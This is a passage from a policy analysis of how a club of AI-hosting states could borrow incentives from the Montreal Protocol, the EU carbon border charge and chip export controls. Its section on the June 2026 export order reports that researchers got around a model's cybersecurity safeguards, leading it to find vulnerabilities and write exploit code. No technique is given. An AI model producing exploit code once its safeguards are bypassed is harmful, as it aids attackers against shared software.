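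The Montreal Protocol's trade clause, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 4*, required each party to ban imports of the first group of ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties from 1 January 1990. Later amendments extended the ban to other groups. From 1993 parties also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-parties. Staying out became more costly as each new member joined, because outsiders had fewer countries to trade the chemicals with.

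Goods that contained the chemicals were a possible loophole. According to Brack's study of the treaty and trade, the parties had three years to draw up a list of such products. Any party that did not object to the list then had a year to ban imports of those products from non-parties. The parties also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible.

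A country could avoid all these restrictions without joining if it submitted data and the parties found that it was keeping to the treaty's limits. The parties then had to treat it like a member for trade purposes. A small committee of the parties examined the data. The penalty therefore applied to countries that kept producing and using the chemicals freely, and a government that objected to the treaty for another reason could avoid it.

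Participation in the Montreal Protocol became almost universal. The OECD counted 163 ratifications in 1997, and DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000) counted 170 parties, many of which had also accepted the later amendments. Barrett, the economist who expects outsiders to retaliate against a climate tariff, gives the trade restrictions much of the credit. A technical note prepared for the plastics treaty talks, *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), also presents such provisions as a way to encourage ratification and prevent free-riding. It cites the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste as further examples.

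The negotiators disagreed afterwards about the purpose of the restrictions. Brack reports that some thought the main aim was to get as many countries as possible to join. Others saw participation as a side effect of rules meant to stop the industry from moving to countries without controls.

The ban took effect in January 1990, and that June the parties agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Either the ban or the money could explain their decisions, so the dates don't show how much the ban contributed. Both governments had pressed for the money. The OECD lists the financing mechanism among the treaty's four main innovations and mentions the trade restrictions separately as a novelty.

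Membership was also fairly inexpensive. Chemical companies found replacements for most uses of CFCs, so governments were not asking their citizens to give up refrigeration. In Nordhaus's model, a modest penalty works when membership costs are low. DeSombre's subtitle calls the experience "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular," a fair warning that copying the trade ban may not produce the same result.

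The Montreal Protocol's most useful feature for host states is its exemption for non-parties that comply. The draft State Department letter described earlier would make it hard for a country in the American-led Pax Silica group to join a rival initiative. Under a similar exemption, such a country could apply the club's inspection standard, submit the evidence and avoid the penalty without joining. This would bring more data centers under the standard, although the club would have to persuade outsiders to open their records.

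Trade restrictions like the Montreal Protocol's would be harder to enforce on AI services. Customs officers can test a cylinder of gas for CFCs, but they can't tell from an AI model's answer whether it came from an inspected data center, just as they can't tell from a circuit board whether it was cleaned with CFCs. A club would have to rely on the company's records of where it did the processing. The Montreal parties also included the main producers of the chemicals, so they could withhold supplies from non-members. Most states that host AI computing buy their chips from other countries and have no similar supply to withhold.

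### A climate club without a penalty

The G7 adopted the name of Nordhaus's idea, "climate club", in 2022, during Germany's presidency. The International Energy Agency (IEA) dates the Climate Club's full launch to 1 December 2023, during the UN climate conference in Dubai, and counts 36 founding members. Lockwood and Pastor (2024), in *Accelerating industrial decarbonisation*, identify them as 35 countries and the European Union. The IEA and the OECD serve as the club's interim secretariat.

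Members of the Climate Club pledge to carry out the Paris Agreement in full, aim for net-zero emissions around mid-century and speed up the decarbonization of industry. Most had already made similar promises elsewhere. The club sets no common carbon price, and nonmembers pay no tariff. The IEA describes it as an "open, co-operative and inclusive forum," nearly the opposite of the exclusive club in Nordhaus's theory.

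The Climate Club mainly produces analysis and advice. Lockwood and Pastor, who both worked for the OECD, explain that it concentrates on heavy industry in emerging and developing economies, where much of the growth in production will occur. The OECD's *Climate Club Financial Toolkit 2026 Update* (2026) collects case studies and financial instruments that have helped such countries attract private money. It also assesses the economics of low-carbon cement, steel and petrochemicals. The toolkit could help a government finance a cleaner steel plant, but the OECD publishes it, so non-members can read it too.

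The Climate Club, then, hardly counts as a club by the tests of club theory. It began with more members than most of the simulated coalitions in the previous section, as one would expect when joining requires little, so its size is not evidence that governments would accept demanding obligations in order to join. It may still reduce emissions by making projects easier to finance, and an agreed way of measuring emissions from steelmaking would be useful if members later wanted to link their trade rules.

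A group of AI hosts could easily start the same way, with a declaration, a secretariat and a guide to inspecting data centers. But if it wanted members to reject projects that failed inspection, it would need to agree on the benefit or penalty before admitting countries. Governments that had joined a discussion group would have little reason to later accept a rule that might cost them a large investment. By then, an open group might also include countries that competed for investment by having no such rule.

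A host state might risk more by joining even a discussion group than members do by joining the Climate Club, if joining endangered its supply of American chips. A small membership could then reflect American pressure, so it would not prove that host states disliked the conditions.

### How the EU's carbon border charge works

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) extends a domestic rule to imports. Large industrial plants in the EU must hold a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. They buy permits at auction or from one another in the EU's emissions trading system, though the EU still gives some away. CBAM requires importers of iron and steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity to buy certificates at a similar price.

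The calculation begins with embedded emissions, the emissions released in making the goods. The regulation, as EU Monitor reproduces it, then adjusts the number of certificates to reflect the free permits that EU producers still receive, and reduces it in line with any carbon price already paid in the country of origin.

Suppose making a ton of steel releases two tons of carbon dioxide, and the EU's benchmark for that kind of steel is 1.4 tons. In 2026 the importer subtracts 97.5 percent of the benchmark, or 1.365 tons, and owes certificates for the remaining 0.635 tons. S&P Global reports a certificate price of €75.36 a ton for the first quarter of 2026, so the importer owes about €48. If the producer had already paid €20 a ton at home on those 0.635 tons, the importer would owe about €35.

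The adjustment for free permits shrinks each year until the EU stops issuing them to these industries in 2034, as the WTO Center's *How will free allocation be accounted for* explains. If the exporting country has no carbon price and the certificate price stays the same, the importer of that ton of steel would then pay about €151. Exporters can therefore expect the charge to rise well above its 2026 level.

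From 2023 to 2025, the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) only required importers to report emissions. The full system has applied since 1 January 2026 (European Commission, *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*). The Commission sets 2026 certificate prices quarterly from the average price at permit auctions (European Commission, *First CBAM certificate price is now available*, 2026) and will move to weekly prices in 2027.

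On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 more products in 2028, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). These products all contain a lot of steel or aluminum and have undergone only minor processing. Both sides still have to formally adopt the agreement.

### Why it is not Nordhaus's tariff

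Nordhaus's uniform tariff would apply the same rate to a shirt as to a steel beam. CBAM covers only a short list of goods, and the charge depends on the emissions from making them. A clean foreign steelmaker pays little even if its government has no climate policy, and shirtmakers in the same country pay nothing.

The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) calls CBAM a tool to prevent carbon leakage and promote decarbonization worldwide. That purpose explains why CBAM charges for the carbon content of goods, which is enough to prevent leakage for goods sold in the EU. The EU can also argue that it treats foreign and domestic producers alike, which is its defense against the accusation that CBAM breaks trade law. It could not use that defense for a tariff on shirts meant to punish a country for its power stations' emissions.

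This design makes the penalty much weaker. Dolphin and Ferrucci (2026), in *Greening at the border*, find that the effect on trade is small overall but heavy for some suppliers of iron, steel and aluminum. The goods covered account for between 0.15 and 0.6 percent of the world's emissions, according to Fischer and Mehling (2026), in *Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM*. CBAM should therefore have very little effect on most countries, though a large one on a few.

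The EU's carbon border adjustment resembles a club because it deducts carbon prices paid abroad from the charge on imports. Resources for the Future's *How Carbon Border Adjustments Might Drive Global Climate Policy Momentum* gives the example of Mozambique, which sent over 95 percent of its aluminum exports to the EU in 2019. If Mozambique put an equivalent carbon price on its smelters, they would bear roughly the same cost as under the EU's charge, but the money would go to Mozambique's treasury instead of the EU's. That revenue would give Mozambique a reason to adopt the policy even if its government did not care about the climate.

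The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) fully exempts countries whose emissions markets are linked to the EU's, such as Norway and Switzerland. This exemption is CBAM's closest equivalent to club membership.

### Did other countries follow?

Many countries have adopted or planned carbon prices since the EU announced CBAM in 2019. Fischer and Mehling report that the number of carbon taxes and trading systems outside the EU rose from 32 that year to 57 in August 2025. Resources for the Future counts 44 policy advances in 37 countries between January 2019 and July 2024, including some that governments had only begun to discuss. Clausing et al. (2025) note that China extended its emissions market to industries that CBAM targets, and that other governments have cited CBAM as a reason for considering a carbon price.

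Countries also had their own climate targets and budgets to consider, so those totals alone cannot show that CBAM was the cause. A better test is whether the countries that stood to pay more were more likely to act. *Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels research institute Bruegel, applied this test to 163 countries from 2014 to 2025. Countries more exposed to CBAM through their exports announced significantly more carbon-pricing policies after 2019. Each additional percentage point of exposure raised the probability of adoption by about 2 percent on average.

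This is fairly good evidence that a trade charge can spread a policy, but some of the most exposed countries, including Türkiye and Ukraine, are candidates to join the EU and have other reasons to copy its laws. An announcement can also come years before a company pays anything. The average effect is small, as one would expect from a charge that covers so few goods.

The response to CBAM came mostly from high- and upper-middle-income countries. Bruegel's companion article, *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026), calls CBAM a unilateral version of a climate club and says that lower-income countries have barely responded, probably because they lack administrative capacity and money. Mozambique, for example, may have good reason to tax its smelters, but it still needs officials who can measure their emissions and collect the tax. Bruegel recommends technical assistance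 of the kind that the Montreal Protocol's fund helped to provide.

Policies adopted abroad could matter far more than the EU's charge. Fischer and Mehling cite an estimate that new or expanded systems in Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and Vietnam could extend carbon pricing to another 12.5 percent of world emissions. Their effect depends on whether they cover whole industries. Goods exported to the EU usually make up only 1 to 6 percent of a country's output, so a government could satisfy the EU by pricing the carbon in those exports alone, without pricing it in the rest of the country's output.

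The Commission tried to close this loophole in draft rules of May 2026. A country's trading system would qualify for a deduction only if it imposed obligations on all operators in the relevant industries. Free permits and refunds would reduce the carbon price that counts toward the deduction. A company could use international carbon credits for no more than 10 percent of the emissions covered by its home scheme. Fischer and Mehling support most of these limits but want exporters' governments to have more ways to keep the revenue, because the EU did not create CBAM to raise money.

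### Objections and exemptions

Although CBAM is much narrower than Nordhaus's tariff, it has provoked the hostility that critics of the tariff predicted. India and South Africa have repeatedly criticized the EU for acting alone, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), and trade became a central dispute at the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025. Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) described growing opposition before the next conference. The Centre for European Reform reports that China and India have threatened to complain to the World Trade Organization. Russia opened a case there in May 2025.

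The United States used its bargaining power instead, and in a joint trade statement of August 2025 the Commission promised to work on additional flexibility for American companies in how it applies CBAM. Pressure for exceptions also comes from inside the EU. In June 2026 member governments backed letting the Commission exempt goods from the charge, but set a higher financial threshold for doing so than the Commission had proposed (Makuch 2026, *Member countries back EU Commission's carbon border tax kill switch*). The December agreement allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that would harm the EU's internal market.

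These exceptions make the charge easier to accept but less certain. A foreign government may delay introducing a carbon price if it expects the EU to suspend the charge when prices rise.

Britain has chosen to cooperate with the EU, agreeing to link their emissions markets so that each side exempts the other's goods from border charges. HMRC's *Draft legislation* (2026), published in November, would exempt goods from the EU and other linked countries from Britain's version of CBAM, which is due in 2027. British steelmakers will have to wait a year longer for the same treatment from the EU, and their trade association wants the government to reverse the early exemption, according to Haas (2026), in *UK Steel urges government to reverse early CBAM exemption*.

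### Applying the EU's method to data centers

Host states could borrow CBAM's deduction, which lets an outside government keep money by adopting the rule itself. Suppose the EU and a group of host states charged AI companies an inspection fee for services supplied from uninspected data centers. A country that ran equivalent inspections of the data centers on its territory could collect the fee itself, and the club would waive its own. The company would pay about the same either way, so a host that introduced inspections would be less likely to lose the project.

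An inspection fee might be too small to persuade anyone. A carbon price raises revenue on every ton, whereas an inspection fee only has to cover the inspectors, and a government hoping for a data center worth billions of dollars would probably not change its policy over a fee that small. The club could charge well above the cost of inspection, but companies and their home governments would then have good reason to call the fee a tariff.

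Equivalence would also be harder to judge for AI rules than for carbon prices. The EU can subtract a foreign carbon price of €20 from its own price of €75, but it is much less clear how much credit a country should get if it inspects a data center's security without asking which models companies train there.

CBAM's limited reach would be a more serious problem for AI. A steelmaker can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. An AI company could likewise serve European users from an inspected data center in Finland while training its next model at an uninspected site in another country. A charge on the service would not cover that site unless the club also traced where the company had trained the model.

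## Access to AI chips as the reward for joining

A club could act when a country tries to buy chips, so that it would not need to trace where a company later trained its model. Few companies make advanced AI chips, and most host states have to import them, so an exporting government can exclude a country by refusing an export license. Only states that accepted common safety rules would get chips.

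The United States already controls chip exports for its own purposes. In June 2026 it also used export law to cut foreigners off from two AI models, with no exemption for allied countries. These actions give some evidence of what access to AI chips is worth as a reward when one government controls it.

### Three ways to make access conditional

In 2023 Robert Trager and eleven co-authors proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies or individual models. A country would qualify if its regulators enforced the agreed standards. Certified countries could ban imports of goods made with AI in uncertified countries and stop exporting specialized chips to them. They also suggested requiring both bans for certification. This would address a weakness of many sanctions, because a member that continued the banned trade would lose its certificate.

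*Governing Through the Cloud* gives the main duties to compute providers, the companies that rent out chips. They would check who their customers are, record how much compute each uses, and in some cases cut off a customer who broke the rules. Providers could probably develop ways to tell a large training run from ordinary use, because they already have billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware. Without seeing a customer's code, though, they can't confirm what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

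The paper's precedent is the fight against money laundering, in which banks keep records, verify identities and block suspicious payments. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the standards for this work and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks elsewhere are more cautious about doing business with the listed countries, which gives those countries' governments a reason to improve. In an AI version, the incentive would be access to chips instead of access to foreign banks.

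Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a Secure Chips Agreement. Each state would first need its own rules requiring frontier AI developers to assess the risks before a large training run, protect the model from theft, report on the use of their biggest data centers and let independent testers examine the model before release. An international agency would certify the state's rules, and only certified states could import advanced chips. The agreement is patterned on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons accept inspections and can get help with civilian nuclear power.

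Belfield would begin with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique number, followed by random audits of who holds the chips. Auditors might also send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The check would not show the auditor the content of the work.

| Design | What a state must do | What it gains | What it loses by refusing | Who controls the reward |
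|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified jurisdictions (Trager and co-authors) | Enforce international standards, and possibly restrict trade with uncertified states | Trade in AI products and chips | Export markets for AI products, and chip imports | A new organization certifies; each trading state enforces |
| The banking model (*Governing Through the Cloud*) | Make compute providers check customers and keep records | Normal access to chips | Easy access to chips | Chip-exporting states and compute providers |
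| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Run a certified system of frontier AI regulation | Permission to import advanced chips | Advanced chip imports | An international agency certifies; exporting states grant licenses |

An international body could judge compliance under any of these designs, but it would have no chips to supply. A certified host would still depend on exporting governments, above all the US government, to honor the certificate.

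The reward would also lose value if developers needed fewer chips. Belfield assumes that progress will keep requiring more and more compute, but accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* traces American controls on advanced chips from October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set up a worldwide licensing system.

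The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, could buy chips with few restrictions. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could buy practically none. Most countries, including India and the United Arab Emirates, were in the middle tier.

According to the White House's summary at the time, ordinary buyers in a middle-tier country could together import about 50,000 advanced chips. The limit doubled to 100,000 if the country's government signed an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with America's. An approved company based in the United States or a close ally could exceed these limits and place up to 7 percent of its worldwide AI compute in any one middle-tier country.

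The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful models. Outside the embargoed countries, only companies headquartered in top-tier countries could store them, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The data centers that held the weights had to meet strict standards for cybersecurity, physical protection, staff vetting and independence from untrusted suppliers. Models that anyone could download were exempt.

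The doubled limit resembles a member-only benefit, since a host could qualify for more chips by accepting common rules. But the rules were mainly meant to keep American technology out of Chinese hands, and barely covered model safety. A host also had no published test it could pass to reach the top tier.

The incentive was never tested. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have hurt relations with the dozens of countries placed in the second tier. Any tiered club faces this difficulty, because the countries it hopes to attract may resent being labeled second-tier.

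### Deals with one host at a time

The United States then struck bilateral bargains. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to finance American data centers at least as large as the ones it would build at home with American chips. It also promised to bring its security rules closer to Washington's and prevent the diversion of American technology. That November the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements.

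These deals are good evidence that a host will accept conditions, and give up a lot, to obtain chips. But the supplier set the conditions, and each government negotiated alone. If one Gulf state had asked for the right to inspect the models in its data centers, Washington could have offered the chips to its neighbor instead. Some newer deals offer access to the models themselves in exchange for hosting, which raises separate questions about what a guarantee is worth.

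### Pax Silica

The American-led group Pax Silica began on December 12, 2025, when the United States signed a declaration with Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom (Hudson Institute, *Pax Silica*, 2026). India joined at the AI summit in New Delhi in February. By late June the group had 24 member countries, to which Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* adds the European Union and Taiwan.

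According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some commentators have called it a club whose insiders could control the chokepoints in the chip supply chain. So far it has few of the powers it would need to do that. Bean reports criticism that it is non-binding and unfocused, and found few tangible results by mid-2026. Its projects include a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University and an industrial zone in the Philippines. Prokerala's *AI security* (2026) also lists $50 million in aid for a logistics system in Panama. Bean warns that the strategy will fail if partners see no clear benefits, and none of these projects entitles a member to chips.

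Ten participants went further in November 2026 with the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026). *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reported that in early December it was still unclear how the United States would finance and monitor a proposed $250 million fund.

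Pax Silica could still grow into a real supplier club. The working groups bring several chip-supplying countries together with two Gulf hosts, and their members could later agree on common export rules. But those rules might not favor safety conditions. In June, 35 governments signed a joint statement on AI under the initiative, and MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. If a host that signed it later required inspections, Washington could use the statement to argue against them.

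### How Washington withdrew two models

On June 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations for defending software against attack. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

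The Commerce Department responded with a letter, which Anthropic received on June 12. It ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its older models continued to work.

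The government did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which also govern chip exports. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, effective immediately and without public comment. It had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

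American export law was an awkward fit because it has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of online software, and someone who uses a model online receives its answers but never a copy of its weights. The Diffusion Rule had created a control on weights. The Harvard Law Review treats that control as rescinded, but the former US official Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the Trump administration was simply not enforcing it.

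The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that much weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were right, an attacker could get elsewhere almost everything the order denied to foreigners.

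Others suspected a different motive for the order. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions claims that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and that the order continued an older dispute over the Pentagon's use of its models.

The department eased the controls in stages. On June 26 it let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on July 1, but access to Mythos 5 resumed only for a set of American organizations while Anthropic and the government discussed the company's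 other partners in the US and abroad.

Alongside the return, Anthropic promised the American government earlier access to its most advanced models for testing, quick notice of serious security problems and a large allocation of compute for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. The Center for American Progress argues that the June order turned a nominally voluntary system into licensing in practice. Host states might want many of these promises for themselves, and Washington obtained them without offering other governments a part.

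### What allied hosts lost

The order depended on the user's nationality, so the data center's location made no difference. In Britain, the member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. British users got no exemption, even though Britain was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

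Americans lost access to Fable 5 for as long as allies did, but allies were at a disadvantage when Mythos 5 partially returned. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the June 26 letter, which covered the approved institutions and their foreign employees. A British engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5 before a British hospital could.

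The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and users could switch to older models, so the direct damage was probably limited. Governments were more worried about the precedent. A European Commission spokesperson said such measures should not discriminate against partners (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* found that allies' reactions were mixed, but more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts asked Washington to lift the restrictions.

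The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that hosting data centers in France might give the country leverage in negotiations with the United States, but could not prevent Washington from cutting off American services again. It also warned that new data centers would do little for France's independence if American companies used most of the computing power.

Chips already in a host's data center are harder to take away than access to an online model. If Washington stopped selling chips to France, the installed ones would keep running until they wore out or became obsolete. The penalty would therefore take effect gradually, mainly through canceled expansions, and a host that had just filled its data centers could leave a club without much immediate loss. Security features that let a supplier disable chips remotely would speed up the penalty, but they would also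 give the supplier the same kind of switch that alarmed Europe in June.

### What the reward is worth

Chip suppliers can exclude outsiders far more easily than host states can. Unlike a tariff on unrelated goods, denying chips also reduces how much of the dangerous work an outsider can do.

Unlike a modest tariff, which brings revenue to the country that imposes it, a refused export license brings none and may lose a sale. The manufacturer loses little while chips are scarce, because it can sell them to someone else. Once supply catches up, every excluded country is a lost customer, and companies will lobby for exemptions. The June order put similar pressure on the government. Rozenshtein pointed out that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly.

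Substitutes limit the penalty from the other side. An excluded country loses only the difference between American chips and the next best choice. A simple condition shows when a host would join a club that offered chip access:

(p − q)(V − S) > C − b

Here V is the yearly value of American chips to the host, and S is the value of the best substitute. A member gets the American chips with probability p, and an outsider gets them with probability q. C is the cost of the hosting condition, and b is the host's own share of the extra safety.

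Suppose American chips are worth $10 billion a year to a host, the alternative is worth $6 billion, and meeting the condition for membership costs the host $2 billion more than it gains in safety. A member has a 95 percent chance of getting the chips and an outsider 15 percent. Membership then adds 0.8 × $4 billion, or $3.2 billion, so the host joins. If the alternative's value rises to $8 billion, membership adds only $1.6 billion and the host stays out. The host also stays out if the alternative is still worth $6 billion but a member's chance of getting the chips falls to 60 percent, because membership then adds only $1.8 billion.

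China's experience suggests that substitutes can improve quickly. According to an article in Lawfare, three years of tightening chip controls did not open a lasting gap between American and Chinese AI. In late 2024, Chinese models that anyone can download accounted for less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. In 2026, they accounted for about 61 percent of usage among its top models. The article suggests that the controls may have sped up this change.

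That evidence is weaker for chips than for models. Customers choose the Chinese models partly because they are cheap, and OpenRouter's users are not typical of all AI users. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate, so the controls may well have held back its hardware even as its developers learned to do more with less compute. A small host has no chip industry of its own and would have to buy whatever China could spare. The reward for joining is therefore still large for such a host, though it will shrink if Chinese chips become plentiful.

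European governments also started looking for alternatives. Nine days before the June order, the European Commission had proposed a package to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years. After the order, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, called for the EU to pool compute with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. Plans like these take years and still depend heavily on American chips, so they do not yet weaken Washington's position much.

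For a host club, p is the most troublesome part of the condition. A member could obey every rule and still lose access because of a dispute between Washington and one company, as British users did in June. If Washington treated a host club as a rival to Pax Silica, as the State Department's draft letter suggests it might, p could fall below q, and chip access would be a reason to stay out. A chip reward therefore needs a binding American promise to supply certified hosts, with published grounds for any refusal and time to appeal.

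### Suppliers other than the United States

Other countries also control parts of the chip supply chain. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between six and 59 for each item on the international control list for nuclear technology.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Japanese companies lead in the light-sensitive chemicals that coat the silicon during printing, and they supply much of the silicon. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. Their only large competitor is Micron, an American company.

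The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, after the United States pressed them to join its campaign against China. A Dutch refusal to export works well against a country that wants to manufacture advanced chips, because only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make them.

The same refusal would do little to a host that buys finished chips. The UAE doesn't need a lithography machine, and the Netherlands doesn't control where Nvidia sends the processors that Taiwanese factories make with Dutch equipment. To put pressure on the UAE, the Dutch government would have to make the factories promise not to supply uncertified hosts, or threaten to withhold new machines and servicing. That would threaten Taiwan and the United States as much as the UAE. It would also hurt ASML. The US government claims authority over many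 of ASML's machines because they contain American technology.

South Korea is closer to the finished product. It could in principle sell memory on the condition that the completed processor went only to certified hosts, and withholding memory would disrupt production within months. But SK Hynix and Samsung would risk losing their largest AI customers, and Micron would be ready to take some of the business.

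The three countries could therefore use their position more easily to bargain with the United States than to punish outsiders. Together they could ask for guaranteed chip deliveries, or a vote on which hosts qualify, in return for continued cooperation on export controls. One recent proposal tries to answer the harder question of whether middle powers could penalize outsiders without American support. A host club would benefit from recruiting at least one of the three suppliers early. The Netherlands would be an attractive candidate. It signed neither Pax Silica's founding declaration nor the one in San Francisco, although the EU has joined the wider group.

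### The dangers that stay outside

A coalition that keeps chips from outside countries may also lose the ability to monitor those countries. Countries without certification would have no duty to report accidents or admit inspectors, and developers could move there to avoid the rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* gives this as the reason its own scheme would need wide international adoption. China is the obvious case because it makes its own chips and frontier models. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attacks the November agreement and calls its signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is politicizing the supply chain. The newspaper has a political motive, but its complaint would probably appeal to other excluded governments too.

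Cybersecurity is a concrete example of the objection, because the same software runs in many countries. Anthropic had let 200 institutions in 15 countries use an earlier Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). A vulnerability that a hospital in one country fails to find may exist in hospitals everywhere. Keeping a powerful model from outsiders can slow attackers, but it also takes a tool away from people who would have used it to fix shared software.

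Supporters of certification reply that their club need not stay closed. Under Belfield's plan, any state can qualify by regulating its own developers properly, and the international agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI. A country outside the club could get chips at any time by accepting inspection. Until it did, the club would deny it chips, which would limit how much unsupervised training it could do. Pax Silica makes no comparable offer because its purpose is to strengthen one side of a rivalry.

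The reply is convincing for a country that needs imported chips and could realistically pass the test, but much less so for China, which might refuse foreign inspectors even if Washington offered to sell it every chip it wanted. A club could still exchange accident reports and warnings about software vulnerabilities with China without selling it chips. That exchange would have to come without membership conditions, because members also benefit when an outsider fixes a dangerous flaw.

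## What a hosting condition costs: the Carnegie data-center model

A government deciding whether to join a club needs to know what the club's rules would cost, and the chip-access example only assumed a figure. Much of the cost of a data-center rule would come from companies building elsewhere, so that cost depends on how much the rule costs those companies. A June 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins and colleagues offers a way to estimate this, using a financial model of why companies build in one country and not another. The model was not designed to study safety rules, but such a rule burdens a company mainly by delaying it or adding to its expenses, and the model can be used to estimate the cost of both.

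### How the model values a data center

The model covers a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center over 12 years in each of ten countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia. In each case, a large technology company equips the data center with Nvidia's GB200 chips and pays for it out of its own cash flow. The model compares the company's spending on chips, construction, cooling, electricity, staff and taxes with its revenue from renting out the chips.

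The Carnegie model assumes that an hour of GB200 computing initially rents for $10, slightly below the lowest price listed on online marketplaces in May 2026, and that the chips are busy 70 percent of the time. The rental price falls as newer chips appear, and the company replaces its chips every four years. If the company uses the chips for its own AI models, the rent they could have earned is counted as revenue.

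The model adds up a site's future cash flows, discounted at about 6 percent a year, to get its life cycle value. At that rate, $106 due next year counts as $100 today. The site would still be worth something after 12 years, so the model also includes a final value of eight times the site's average yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. The total for the American site is roughly $10 billion.

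The company can wait for a grid connection, which takes 30 months in the United States, or start after 18 months with its own gas turbines or engines and connect to the grid later. The main results are an average of these two options.

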